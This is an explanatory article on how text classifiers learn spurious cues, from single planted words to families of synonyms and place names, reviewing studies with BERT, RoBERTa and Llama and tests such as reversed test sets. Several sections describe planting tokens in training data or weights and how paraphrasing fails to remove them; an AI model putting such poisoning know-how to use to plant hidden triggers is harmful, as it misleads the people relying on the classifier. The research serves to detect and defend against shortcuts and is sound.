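# Spurious cues spread over many phrasings: how text classifiers learn and generalise them

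## Single words, families of phrases, and how to test what a classifier learned

A text classifier assigns each text one label from a fixed list. People use classifiers to pick out spam, flag abusive comments, and sort reviews into favourable and unfavourable. Developers rarely write a classifier's rules by hand. Instead, they train it on labelled examples, from which it can learn rules nobody intended. If a word happens to accompany one label in the examples, the classifier can come to rely on that word even though it has nothing to do with the task. It can also come to rely on a group of related phrases, and may then react to wordings that weren't in the examples.

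*Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) represents a sentence from a film review as a sequence of words $s = \langle w_1 \dots w_k \rangle$ with a label $y$, which is $1$ for positive and $-1$ for negative. A feature function turns $s$ into a vector of numbers $x$, and a classification function $f(x;\theta)$ turns $x$ into a label. Training searches for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the total error on the labelled examples. In the simplest version, $x$ counts how often each vocabulary word occurs, and $\theta$ holds one weight per word.

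Most recent classifiers start instead from a pretrained language model, a network that has already processed a large amount of unlabelled text. Kurtyigit, Schulte im Walde and Fraser (2026), in *Learning the Cue or Learning the Word?*, describe a typical design for a different task, telling metaphorical verbs from literal ones. The pretrained model RoBERTa takes in the sentence as pieces of a word or less and computes a vector (an embedding) for each piece, which reflects the surrounding sentence. The classifier averages the vectors it needs, and an added linear layer turns the average into a probability for each label. Fine-tuning trains both RoBERTa and the added layer on labelled examples, in this case in five passes with batches of 32. Some researchers freeze the pretrained model and train only the added layer. In both cases, pretraining shapes the embeddings so that words that occur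 in similar contexts tend to lie close together, and what the classifier learns about one word can therefore carry over to words with similar embeddings.

Wang and Culotta fitted the word-counting version to movie reviews and inspected the heaviest weights. "Enjoyable", "masterpiece" and "Spielberg" all counted towards a positive label. "Seagal", an actor known for martial-arts films, counted more heavily towards a negative label than "failure" did. They call a correlation genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to be a determining factor in choosing the label. "Wonderful" meets this definition, but "Spielberg" doesn't, since a reviewer can give a Spielberg film a bad review.

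The link between "Spielberg" and positive reviews is a spurious correlation because it holds in the training data but is not part of the task. The cue is the feature of the text that carries the link, here the name. A shortcut is a classifier's learned reliance on the cue. People decide which correlations count as spurious. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, leave that decision to an analyst with a particular use in mind, and note that judging a review's sentiment partly by the film's genre may be reasonable in one application but not in another.

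Classifiers do not always use the cues in their training data. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, worked mainly on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They selected ten surface patterns that were associated with a label in the training data, had a language model rewrite texts to remove a pattern without changing the correct label, and measured how much the classifier's probability changed. BERT, an older relative of RoBERTa, used nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa used six. Neither model used the pattern of "always" or "every" in one sentence and "never" or "no" in the other, although it made the odds of its label about ten times higher in the data.

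A classifier can learn a shortcut from a small share of its training data. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted one actor's name in positive film reviews and another's in negative ones, then fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. When the names appeared in only 0.3% of the training reviews, a misleading name cut accuracy by 33 points on average. At 1%, GPT-2 misclassified every review that contained the wrong actor's name.

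### From one name to a family of phrases

In an invented collection of film reviews, positive reviews often mention the month of the visit ("I saw it in March") and negative ones rarely do. This link could come from a common cause, if enthusiasts both rate films highly and keep viewing diaries, or from a selection effect, if whoever assembled the collection took the positive reviews from a diary site. In either case, the link is spread across words such as "March" and "April", each of which accounts for only part of it. Together they form a cue family, a set of different phrases that have something in common and jointly go with one label.

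What the members share can differ a good deal, and the difference decides how far a shortcut could spread.

- **Meaning.** The phrases are interchangeable: "in March", "during March", "in the third month of the year". Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, built a family of this kind from fifteen ways of saying "honestly".
- **Category.** The phrases name different things of one sort. March is not April, but both are months. Zhou and colleagues used countries and cities.
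- **Topic.** The texts mention one subject in whatever words they like: "just after Easter", "the week the clocks changed". Nobody can write out the full list. Zhou and colleagues call this a concept and give the example of remarks about a beer's aroma in reviews that the classifier should rate for mouthfeel.
- **Sentence form.** The phrases share only a frame, such as "I saw it in" followed by anything at all.

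(Zhou and colleagues also count writing style, formal against casual for instance, as a carrier of spurious correlations. Style runs through the entire text, so there is no phrase to insert or withhold.)

Real phrases usually belong to several of these families at once. "I saw it in March" and "I saw it in April" share a category, a topic, a frame and four of their five words. If a classifier reacts to "I saw it in November", which was not in its training data, it might have learned to respond to months, to dates of any kind, or only to the string "I saw it in". All three rules fit the training data equally well.

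Tests built for single words can fail when a cue is spread over many phrasings. When Ravuru and Srivastava remove a wording, they use a fixed check on the text to confirm that it is gone. A rewrite that replaced "frankly" with "to be honest" would pass a check for "frankly", but the cue would remain for a classifier that reacts to the meaning. One of their results may illustrate this problem. On two sets of film reviews, they removed words strongly linked to a label, mostly ordinary sentiment words, and BERT's probabilities moved by less than one point on average. They expected this because such words express what the task measures. The rewritten reviews probably still expressed the same opinions in other words, so the result doesn't show that BERT ignores sentiment words.

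### Three questions and four conditions

Three separate questions are easy to confuse: whether the classifier uses the cue, whether the shortcut extends to held-out phrases (members of the family that never appeared in the training data), and whether it also applies to phrases outside the family. If the family is months, a classifier could memorise "March" and ignore "November". It could also react to both months and to "I saw it in Leeds", in which case it has learned something broader than months.

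To tell these cases apart, a tester can make four versions of a set of reviews that differ only in a short inserted sentence. The numbers below are invented. They are the change in the average probability of "positive" relative to the version with the neutral sentence.

| Condition | Inserted sentence | Shift (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase seen in training | "I saw it in March." | +30 points |
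| Held-out phrase | "I saw it in November." | +24 points |
| Similar phrase outside the family | "I saw it in Leeds." | +3 points |
| Neutral insertion of equal length | "The film is in colour." | 0 (baseline) |

The 30 points answer the question about use. For reach, the obvious sum is 24 divided by 30, or 80%, but three of those points also turn up for a city, so they have nothing to do with months. Subtracting them from both sides gives the share of the family-specific effect that carries over:

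$$\frac{24-3}{30-3} = \frac{21}{27} \approx 78\%$$

The correction is small because the classifier's response drops sharply outside the family of phrases. If "I saw it in Leeds" had raised the probability by 20 points, the uncorrected share would still have been 80%, but the corrected share would have been (24−20)/(30−20), or 40%. Most of the apparent spread would then have been a reaction to the frame.

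The neutral insertion cancels out of this fraction, but the test still needs it as a baseline. Any added sentence lengthens a review and slightly dilutes its opinion, so without the baseline we couldn't tell whether the 3 points for Leeds come from the sentence's content or from inserting a sentence at all. Eshuijs and colleagues used a similar control when they traced the shortcut inside GPT-2, comparing the planted actor's name with random names matched for length and gender.

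The fraction is meaningless if the trained phrases have barely more effect than the outside ones. An average of 24 points could come from three months at 32 and one at zero, so the results for individual phrases matter too. Reviews that the classifier already gives a 95% chance of being positive cannot rise by 30 points, which is a reason to use lukewarm or negative reviews, or to measure the shift in log-odds.

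The test also needs a control for pretraining. A held-out phrase is new only to fine-tuning, and a word like "November" appeared many times in RoBERTa's pretraining data. The model may therefore already associate a phrase with positive or negative sentiment, which is more likely for names of famous people than for months. Running the same four conditions on a second classifier, fine-tuned on reviews without the planted link, shows how much of the shift occurs without that link.

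Kurtyigit and colleagues compared trained and held-out items, though for a feature that belongs to the task. They removed every training example for 30 verbs, then tested RoBERTa on those verbs and on 30 others that it had seen. Its F1 score was .817 on the seen verbs and .672 on the held-out ones, compared with about .500 for random guessing. When they hid the verb and left only the sentence around it, the score on seen verbs fell to roughly the level of the held-out ones. So RoBERTa had learned a rule that transferred to new verbs, and knowledge of the particular verb improved its score further. However, the two groups contained different verbs, so some of the gap may come from the choice of verbs. Inserting phrases into identical reviews avoids that problem.

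Researchers who edit single facts inside language models already measure the same three things separately. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) scores each edit for efficacy on the original prompt, generalization to rephrased prompts, and specificity, meaning that facts about nearby subjects don't change. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) still uses all three measures.

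### The reversed test set

The usual way to evaluate a classifier is to set aside a random part of the labelled texts before training and measure accuracy on it. This held-out split does not hold out phrases, and every common phrase will normally appear on both sides. Such a split cannot reveal a shortcut. If nine in ten training reviews that name a month are positive, about nine in ten such reviews in the held-out split will be positive too, and a classifier that answers "positive" whenever a review names a month will be right about the positive ones without using the rest of the text.

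Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. In their toy example, the training images always show stars at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. A simple network trained on these images easily classifies new ones of the same kind. Its accuracy falls to chance when position no longer distinguishes stars from moons, because it had learned the positions.

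A reversed test set for text flips the link between cue and label rather than only breaking it. Zhou and colleagues build one from restaurant reviews rated one to five stars. In training and in the ordinary test set, they insert the cue with a probability that rises from 0% at one star to 100% at five, in steps of 25 points. In the reversed set, which they call the "anti-test" set, the probability falls by the same steps. Wang and Culotta get a similar contrast without inserting cues. They sort existing test sentences into a majority group, where the cue helps, and a minority group, where it misleads, such as negative sentences that contain "Spielberg".

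In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) trained a linear layer on a frozen DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, to predict whether Amazon users found a book review helpful. They planted a token that agreed with the label in 70% of cases in one half of the training data and 90% in the other. Accuracy fell from 0.814 on ordinary validation data to 0.117 on the reversed set. Random guessing would give 0.5, so the classifier was following the token even when the text pointed the other way. The set-up was severe because they had also corrupted a fifth of the labels, which weakened the genuine signal. They then tried a training method that penalises reliance on links whose strength varies between the two halves. In all nine of their planted set-ups, this method raised accuracy on the reversed set but lowered it on ordinary validation data by 2.2 to 11.7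 points, so choosing between the two classifiers by ordinary validation accuracy would have selected the one with the shortcut every time.

A reversed set is most useful alongside unmodified text. In another experiment, Grunenwald and colleagues reused the actor names of Eshuijs and colleagues. Accuracy was 0.870 when the name agreed with the review's sentiment, 0.759 on the original reviews and 0.574 when the name pointed to the wrong sentiment. Of the 30-point gap between agreement and reversal, 11 points come from losing the name's help and about 19 from the name's wrong signal. For a cue family, the tester also has to choose which phrases go into the reversed set. Trained phrases measure only how much the classifier uses the cue, so a second reversed set of held-out phrases is needed to measure how far that use extends to new phrases.

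### Changing only the cue

Veitch and colleagues give the underlying requirement a formal statement. Let $Z$ stand for the information that should not matter, for instance whether a review names a month. Let $X(z)$ be the text that would have existed had $Z$ taken the value $z$, with everything else the same. A classifier $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$$

for all values $z$ and $z'$, with exceptions of probability zero at most. Because $Z$ describes what the text mentions, and no particular word, the condition covers trained and held-out phrases alike.

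It is also stricter than requiring an average shift of zero, because it applies to each text. Upward shifts on some reviews can cancel downward shifts on others, and Grunenwald and colleagues warn that this can happen in their own averaged measure. Counting changed predictions avoids the problem. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) asked the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1 whether hospital discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases for which gender has no diagnostic value. Swapping a single gender word changed between 9.7% and 53.5% of the answers, depending on the disease.

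Nobody can verify the full condition, as Veitch and colleagues point out, because the other version of the text never existed. Tests approximate that version by inserting or swapping a phrase. This works well enough for the name of a month but less well for a topic, because a writer with that topic in mind might have written a different review.

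## A cue planted in one word: "movie", "film" and the effect of rewording

A single-word cue is the simplest case to compare with a cue family. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) planted such cues by deleting training texts. From 50,000 Amazon reviews, they removed every negative review that contained "book" and every positive review that contained "movie". From 50,000 online comments, half of them toxic, they removed the harmless ones that contained "people". In the remaining texts, "book" appeared only in positive reviews, "movie" only in negative reviews and "people" only in toxic comments. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa on each filtered set and, for comparison, on an equally large random sample of the unfiltered texts.

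### Which words lie near "movie"

Chew and colleagues looked at a word's neighbours in the embedding space to find out what fine-tuning had done to it. They gave RoBERTa the word alone, between a start and an end marker, and averaged the vectors from the last layer. They did the same for all 50,265 entries in RoBERTa's vocabulary and ranked these by cosine similarity to the word, which is highest when two vectors point in the same direction. They then repeated this with the fine-tuned model.

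Before fine-tuning, the neighbours of "movie" included "film", "music" and "picture". After training on the filtered reviews, they included "disappointing", "flawed" and "fooled". The neighbours of "book" changed from words like "store" and "library" to "perfect" and "remarkable", and those of "people" from "women" and "citizens" to "stupidity" and "idiots". Chew and colleagues chose "book" and "movie" partly because they started out close together, and training moved them apart. The words drifted in the same way, but less, when they agreed with the label only 80% or 90% of the time.

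The spurious score turns this drift into a number. Let $\mathcal{N}_i^{\theta_0}$ be a word's $i$-th nearest neighbour before fine-tuning and $\mathcal{N}_i^{\theta}$ its $i$-th nearest neighbour afterwards. Let $f^*$ be the probability of one of the two labels according to the RoBERTa trained on unfiltered texts. The score is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|f^*(\mathcal{N}_i^{\theta_0})-f^*(\mathcal{N}_i^{\theta})\right|$$

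with $K=100$. It is high when neutral neighbours give way to strongly positive or negative ones. The published values run well above 1, so they are evidently in percentage points. After training on the filtered texts, "movie" scored 67.4 and "people" 28.72, against 0.09 and 2.79 after training on unfiltered texts. "Film", the control word, scored 0.03 in both cases.

"Film" therefore stayed where it was while "movie" moved. If the two words had moved together, they would have remained neighbours, and the words around "movie" would be unlikely to have changed so completely. This suggests that a shortcut learned on one word does not necessarily extend to a near-synonym.

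The result is narrower than it looks because "film" was not a held-out phrase. The filter applied only to "book" and "movie", so positive reviews that contained "film" but not "movie" stayed in the training data unless something else excluded them. These reviews gave RoBERTa direct evidence that "film" doesn't indicate a negative review.

The score also measures changes in a word's neighbours rather than in the classifier's predictions. Nobody inserted "film" into a review to see whether the classifier's answer changed, and a word may have a different vector on its own than inside a sentence. The formula implies that the score could understate the change in a family of cues. If the names of the twelve months drifted towards praise together, each might keep the other eleven among its nearest neighbours.

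Chew and colleagues also looked at words that happened to correlate with a label in unfiltered data. "Canada" appeared with toxic comments at a ratio of 0.94. Its neighbours changed from Spain, Australia and Italy to "ridiculous" and "stupid", so it too seems to have moved away from other country names. The new neighbours of "gay" and "black", however, were insults and also the names of other groups that toxic comments often target. These names probably moved together because each was separately associated with toxicity in the data, rather than because a shortcut spread from one name to another.

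Ranking the whole vocabulary by this score is a rough way to find spurious words. On short film reviews, a majority of three human judges found that 6 of the top 10 words had no causal relation to the label. For each of the other two datasets, it was 5 of 10. The method doesn't need a list of suspected words, but it examines words one at a time.

### Holding the embeddings in place

If the damage comes from words drifting towards a label, a natural remedy is to limit the drift. Chew and colleagues call their family of methods NFL, for "doN't Forget your Language", and tried four versions:

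- **NFL-F** freezes RoBERTa and trains only the added classification layer.
- **NFL-PT** also freezes RoBERTa's own weights, but trains 40 extra prompt vectors alongside the classification layer.
- **NFL-CO** trains everything, with a penalty on the cosine distance between each token's new vector and its original one.
- **NFL-CP** trains everything, with a penalty on the squared change in the parameters, $\sum_i(\theta^i-\theta_0^i)^2$.

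They measured accuracy on a test set filtered like the training data and on unfiltered reviews that contained at least one cue word.

| Training (Amazon reviews) | Score of "movie" | Accuracy, filtered test set | Accuracy, unfiltered reviews with a cue word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered, ordinary fine-tuning | 67.4 | 95.7% | 53.3% |
| Filtered, NFL-F | 0 | 89.5% | 77.3% |
| Filtered, NFL-CO | 2.28 | 92.9% | 85.7% |
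| Filtered, NFL-CP | 4.83 | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Filtered, NFL-PT | 0 | 94.2% | 92.9% |
| Unfiltered, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.09 | 94.8% | 95.6% |

The classifier that scored 53.3% was probably following the word rather than guessing, though Chew and colleagues describe the figure as random-guess accuracy. The last column mixes reviews where the word agrees with the label and reviews where it points to the wrong one. If these are about equally common, a classifier that always followed the word would be right about half the time.

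The best NFL version recovers most of the loss. On the comments, NFL-CP raised accuracy on texts containing "people" from 50.3% to 80.9% and lowered accuracy on the filtered test set by less than two points. Training on unfiltered data gave 82.2% on the texts containing "people". Deep Feature Reweighting, which retrains only the last layer on unfiltered data, reached 88.9% on the Amazon reviews and 78.0% on the comments.

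The table also gives the best evidence that the spurious score is a poor proxy for a classifier's predictions. NFL-F has a score of zero because its embeddings cannot change, but its accuracy still falls by 12 points when the cue stops helping. The added layer can put weight on "movie" wherever the word lies in the embedding space. NFL-CP has a higher score than NFL-CO, but its accuracy falls much less. So a classifier could have a score of 0.03 for "film" and still react to the word.

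Ordinary fine-tuning separated "movie" from "film", whereas NFL keeps them close together. With NFL, any remaining reliance on "movie" might therefore extend to "film" more easily than after ordinary fine-tuning, which would be a drawback for cue families. This is an inference from the geometry, and Chew and colleagues did not test it. Their main model, RoBERTa, dates from 2019, and no repeat of the neighbour analysis with newer language models was found.

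### One planted token in larger models

Developers now often fine-tune larger models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the pretrained weights alone and learns a small correction to them. If $W_0$ is a weight matrix with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, LoRA replaces it with

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 and a rank $r$ of 1, that means 2,000 trainable numbers instead of a million.

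Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, inserted irrelevant tokens (dates, country names or HTML tags) into training texts of only one class. They used models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters and LoRA ranks from 1 to 64. In the simplest experiment, they added one date to each training text of one class, then one to each of the 25,000 test texts. A classifier trained without planted dates split these texts 14,003 to 10,997 between the two classes. A classifier trained with dates in the first class put 24,686 of the test texts in that class, and one trained with dates in the second class put 24,488 in the second.

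Most of their other results report the gap in accuracy between test texts where the token agrees with the label and clean texts. A 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had a gap of 12.3 points, so size alone did not prevent reliance on the token. For the Llama models on film reviews, the gap was often about one point, but a model can rely heavily on the token and still show a small gap, because a classifier that is right on 96% of clean reviews can gain at most four points. A test set where the token appears with the opposite label would have been more informative.

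The effect of LoRA rank depended on how much text was planted. In one 335-million-parameter model with a single country name in half the texts of one class, the gap grew from 0.67 points at rank 1 to 3.00 at rank 64. When the planted country names came to 10% of each affected text's length, the gap shrank from 8.25 to 3.92. When the single planted token was a date, the gap fell slightly as rank rose. The title's warning about LoRA also needs qualifying, because fine-tuning all the weights produced gaps of 1.46 to 14.79 points.

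Mateos Salles (2026) proposes an explanation of the rank effect in *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts* but does not claim to prove it. A planted token shifts a text's embedding $\phi(x)$ by roughly $\alpha\psi$, where $\psi$ is a fixed direction and $\alpha$ is the strength of the shift. A low-rank correction can represent one direction, but the real task needs several. Extra rank mainly strengthens the shortcut if the token alone predicts most of the labels, but the model uses it to learn the task if the token is prominent and leaves many labels unexplained.

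*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes fine-tuning the model twice. The first run uses LoRA, and its result is discarded after extracting one suspect direction at each place where LoRA adds a correction. The second run projects that direction out of every update. Under the paper's assumptions, with enough data, this removes the whole spurious component and at most a share of order $1/\sqrt{r_T}$ of the task component, where $r_T$ is the number of directions over which the task is spread. How well this works on a cue family would depend largely on whether all the phrases push in the same direction. If "March" and "April" do, one projection removes the effect of both.

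The dates provide some evidence that they might. Mateos Salles reports that different texts received different dates, and concludes that the effect extended to the concept and not only to exact tokens. An example in the code that Mateos Salles and colleagues released draws from the roughly 73,000 dates between 1900 and 2100. The film-review dataset has 12,500 positive training reviews. The classifier still responded to the test dates, although at most about one in six would have appeared in training if each review received one date and the test dates were drawn afresh.

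That is close to a test on held-out phrases, but it doesn't show what family of phrases the classifier learned. All the dates had the same form, such as 2014-09-25, so a classifier could have learned a pattern of digits and hyphens rather than the concept of a date. Inserting "25 September 2014" or a serial number with hyphens would have helped to distinguish the two. The country names came from a list of about 190, so nearly all of those in the test set must also have appeared in training.

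### Paraphrasing the training data

Having a language model reword every training text before fine-tuning might remove a cue that lies in a particular wording. Mateos Salles and colleagues first tested how this affects performance on clean film reviews. DistilBERT scored 76.1% on original reviews when trained on paraphrases, against 79.7% when trained on the originals. A 335-million-parameter model did not score lower with paraphrases, but DialoGPT, a model built for conversation, fell from 78.7% to 59.4%.

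They then planted one token in each training review of the chosen class, using colours, countries, dates, exclamation marks or markup. Llama 3 and Qwen2 paraphrased the reviews without instructions to keep or drop the token. After fine-tuning DistilBERT on the results, they inserted tokens into clean test reviews and counted how often this led to a wrong label. The rate was 50.1% without paraphrasing and 18.8% with it. *Paraphrasing Away Malicious Tokens*, a shorter account of the same work, calls paraphrasing a "partial defense".

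The filter may have worked better than that in this experiment. DistilBERT gets 20% to 24% of clean reviews wrong anyway, so if the 18.8% includes ordinary mistakes, the token may account for little of it. The rate also hardly varied between kinds of token, although Qwen2 kept only 3% of the markup and 21% of the country names. If the shortcut had survived, its effect should have been stronger for country names. The 50.1% is what one would expect if the token had forced every review in a balanced test set into one class.

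Names were much harder to remove. The paraphraser received "effective but too-tepid biopic Argentina" and returned "This biographical movie about Argentina is well-crafted but lacks passion." It treated the planted word as part of the review's content. In another review, the colour "Aquamarine" became the title of the film. Across eight names and numbers, Mistral-7B kept 66.8% of the planted tokens on average and Llama 3 kept 56.7%. Gemma-7B kept only 14.6%, but mostly because it produced fragments instead of paraphrases. Grammar checkers removed even fewer tokens, leaving between 69.5% and 95.1% in place.

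Mateos Salles and colleagues tested the effect of surviving tokens in eight combinations where more than 75% had survived. They fine-tuned DistilBERT on the paraphrased reviews, then inserted the token of the opposite class into clean test reviews. This changed between 62.4% and 85.2% of the predictions. Because they chose these combinations for their high survival rates, the figures show how badly the filter can fail but don't measure how often it fails.

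*Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) tested defences for models whose weights already contained a planted cue before LoRA fine-tuning. Translating texts into another language and back sometimes weakened the cue, but the effect was inconsistent and the method often lowered ordinary accuracy. A cue's meaning also complicates remedies that change the training method. Grunenwald and colleagues found that their penalty on unstable links needed careful calibration when the cue was an actor's name.

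### Could rewording create a cue family?

A paraphraser can replace a cue with a synonym instead of keeping or deleting it. In an illustrative example from Mateos Salles and colleagues, "The movie was boring and too long" becomes "The film dragged on and felt dull." If "movie" was the cue, the negative label is now paired with "film".

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 reviews that contain "movie", all of them negative, and 1,000 that contain "film", half of them negative. The paraphraser swaps one word for the other in 40% of each group, regardless of the label.

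| Reviews containing | Negative before paraphrasing | Negative after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| "movie" | 1,000 of 1,000 (100%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |
| "film" | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 700 of 1,000 (70%) |
| either word | 1,500 of 2,000 (75%) | 1,500 of 2,000 (75%) |

A check of "movie" alone will show an improvement, but the two words together are as strongly associated with the label as before, because swapping words within a family cannot change how often the family appears with a label. Reviews with "film" that contradicted the shortcut are also now proportionally fewer. Treating the two words alike would help a classifier trained on this data more than it would have helped RoBERTa.

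This is an inference, and no published test of it was found. Existing measurements would miss the effect because, like Ravuru and Srivastava's check for a removed wording, they track only the original token. A direct test would collect the phrases the paraphraser substituted for the cue, insert them into clean reviews, and compare the resulting shifts with those of a classifier trained on the original wording. It should also insert synonyms the paraphraser never produced. Zhou and colleagues planted all fifteen of their ways of saying "honestly" themselves, which makes a similar comparison possible without a paraphraser.

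## Fifteen ways of saying "honestly", and unseen countries and cities

Zhou and colleagues planted a single term and two cue families in the same texts, at matching rates. One dataset has 9,500 Yelp reviews for training and 10,000 for testing, spread evenly over ratings of one to five stars. The other, a part of Go Emotions, has 1,619 online comments for training and 680 for testing, each labelled neutral, amusement, joy or excitement. Zhou and colleagues treat these labels as a scale of rising intensity.

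### One planting scheme, three cues

In the one-term condition, they deleted every "honestly" from the texts, then inserted it at the start of a randomly chosen sentence in some of them, as in "Honestly, awesome mouthfeel." On Yelp, the insertion rate rose by 25 percentage points per star, from 0% at one star to 100% at five. For the four emotions, the rates were 0%, 33.3%, 66.7% and 100%.

The synonym condition follows the same scheme, but each inserted phrase is picked at random from a set of fifteen. The set includes "honestly", "to be honest", "frankly speaking", "to come clean" and "in plain terms".

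In the category condition, every text opens with "I wrote this review in" and the name of a country or a city. The rates are now the chance that the name is a country, so one-star reviews always name a city and five-star reviews always name a country. The training texts use 150 countries and 60 cities, and the test texts use 46 other countries and 40 other cities.

Suppose a Yelp classifier predicted five stars whenever a review contained "honestly" and one star whenever it didn't. It would classify 40% of the ordinary test reviews correctly, twice the rate of random guessing. It would misclassify every review in the reversed test set, where all the one-star reviews contain the word and no five-star review does.

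Zhou and colleagues also trained on weaker versions of the link. They multiplied all the insertion rates by a parameter $\lambda$, set to 1, 0.8 or 0.6, and left the test sets at full strength. Because every rate shrinks by the same factor, the mix of ratings among reviews that contain "honestly" stays the same, with 40% at five stars. Among reviews without the word, the share with five stars rises from zero at $\lambda=1$ to about 7% at 0.8 and about 11% at 0.6.

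These few exceptions made a large difference to BERT. At $\lambda=1$, its macro F1 on Yelp was .310 lower on the reversed test set than on the ordinary one, but the drop was only .081 at 0.8 and .023 at 0.6. The drop for synonyms shrank from .203 to .017, and the drop for countries and cities from .334 to .045. The results below are all for $\lambda=1$, so they describe training data in which no five-star review contradicts the cue, a condition few natural datasets meet.

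### BERT and three Llama models

The table gives the drop in macro F1 from the ordinary to the reversed test set. A classifier that ignored the cue would have a drop of about zero.

| Model | Yelp, one term | Yelp, 15 synonyms | Yelp, countries and cities | Emotions, one term | Emotions, 15 synonyms | Emotions, countries and cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | .310 | .203 | .334 | .481 | .337 | .427 |
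| Llama2-7b | .042 | .059 | .043 | .320 | .084 | .019 |
| Llama2-13b | .562 | .142 | .069 | .110 | .023 | .010 |
| Llama3-8b | .099 | .010 | .019 | .229 | .191 | .011 |

BERT, which dates from 2018, learned all three cues on both datasets. The synonyms misled it less than the single term did, and also helped it less. On unmodified Yelp reviews, BERT lost .112 of its ordinary test score after training with "honestly" and .042 after training with the synonyms. The figures are averages over five training runs, which differed little.

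The Llama models mostly show smaller drops, likely in part because they need the cue less. They receive an instruction that explains the rating scale, and after fine-tuning most of them classify about 70% of unmodified Yelp reviews correctly, compared with about 60% for BERT. On Go Emotions, which has far fewer training texts, the single term still caused a drop of .229 for Llama3-8b.

The .562 drop for Llama2-13b, the largest in the table, is probably the result of a failed run. The model got 72.7% of ordinary test reviews right but only 17.6% of unmodified ones, which is below the 20% it would get by giving every review the same rating. Relying on "honestly" doesn't explain a result that low. The published table also has a spreadsheet's division-by-zero error in place of the variance, as happens when the variance is computed from a single value. At $\lambda=0.8$, the drop was only .025.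 The same model's other results on the two occurrence cues are also unsteady. With the synonyms on Yelp, its accuracy on the ordinary test set was only .483, compared with .710 at $\lambda=0.8$. With the single term on Go Emotions, its accuracy dropped by .207 on average, with a standard deviation of about .25.

Macro F1 is a problem for the Llama models on Yelp. With equally many reviews at each rating, accuracy and macro F1 should be close, as they are for BERT. Llama3-8b had an accuracy of .702 and a macro F1 of .701 with the synonyms, but .726 and .555 with the single term. These models write their rating as text, so a few stray outputs such as "0" may have counted as an extra class with a score of zero, which would pull the average down sharply. This is a guess about the scoring, but accuracy avoids the problem. Llama3-8b's accuracy drops by .055 for the single term, .011 for the synonyms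 and .021 for the places. The order is the same as with macro F1, though the single term's lead is about half as large.

### The synonyms in the test set were not new

BERT had almost certainly seen every phrase in the reversed test set during training. The appendix lists a single set of fifteen phrases and mentions no division between training and testing, whereas the description of the places states that the two lists do not overlap. BERT could therefore have learned each phrase as a separate cue, without using their shared meaning, so its drop of .203 does not show that a shortcut spreads across a family of synonyms.

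The single-term and synonym conditions also differ in how often each phrase appears. Across the 9,500 Yelp training reviews, the scheme inserts "honestly" about 4,750 times in the single-term condition, but each phrase only about 317 times in the synonym condition. The smaller drop could mean that a family of phrases is harder to learn than a single word, or only that BERT was trained on fewer examples of each phrase.

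Zhou and colleagues could have separated these explanations by inserting fifteen unrelated phrases at the same rates, but they did not run this control. If "by the way", "on the whole" and thirteen others had misled BERT as much as the synonyms did, that would have shown that the shared meaning contributed nothing.

Holding out some of the fifteen phrases would be the direct test, but it is awkward with this list because the phrases share words as well as a meaning. Four contain "speaking", three begin with "to be", and three contain "frank" or "frankly". If a classifier is trained on "frankly speaking" and "candidly", it has already seen both words in "speaking candidly". All fifteen also stand at the start of a sentence, so a classifier might respond to any opening aside. A fair test would hold out something like "to come clean", which shares little with the rest. It would also include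 an aside with another meaning, such as "by the way", as the similar phrase outside the family.

Zhou and colleagues also used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the parts of the text, to examine individual tokens. They took 100 Yelp test reviews per condition and averaged the values of the planted tokens. A positive value means the token raised a label's score. For BERT, "honestly" had a value of 1.579 for five stars and −.851 for one star, while other tokens were close to zero. Tokens from the synonyms had values of .332 and −.221.

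The average is apparently per token, and it is about a fifth of the single term's effect. The fifteen phrases are 2.6 words long on average, so a whole phrase would contribute about .86 to five stars, a little over half of what "honestly" contributes. This agrees better with the F1 scores than a fifth does.

### Countries and cities that BERT had never seen in training

The category condition is the real test of held-out phrases, and its main result is BERT's drop of .334 on Yelp. None of the 86 place names in the test set had appeared in the planted training sentences, yet they shifted BERT's predictions as strongly as the memorised word "honestly" did. Accuracy fell by .269 with the place names and by .270 with "honestly".

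SHAP values support this reading. Country names in the test reviews had a value of .193 for five stars and −.106 for one star, while city names had −.111 for five stars and .095 for one star. BERT therefore responded to both families and did not just treat everything that wasn't a known city as a country. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, "Austria" pushes the prediction towards five stars.

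The name always appears in the same sentence, "I wrote this review in ...". Countries and cities share this wording, so the wording alone can't tell BERT anything about the rating. The fixed sentence also makes the task easy, because BERT only had to learn to check one position at the start of every text. Nobody tested whether "Austria" would have the same effect in the middle of a review, or in "the waiter came from Austria", so the shortcut may extend to new names but still depend on the original sentence.

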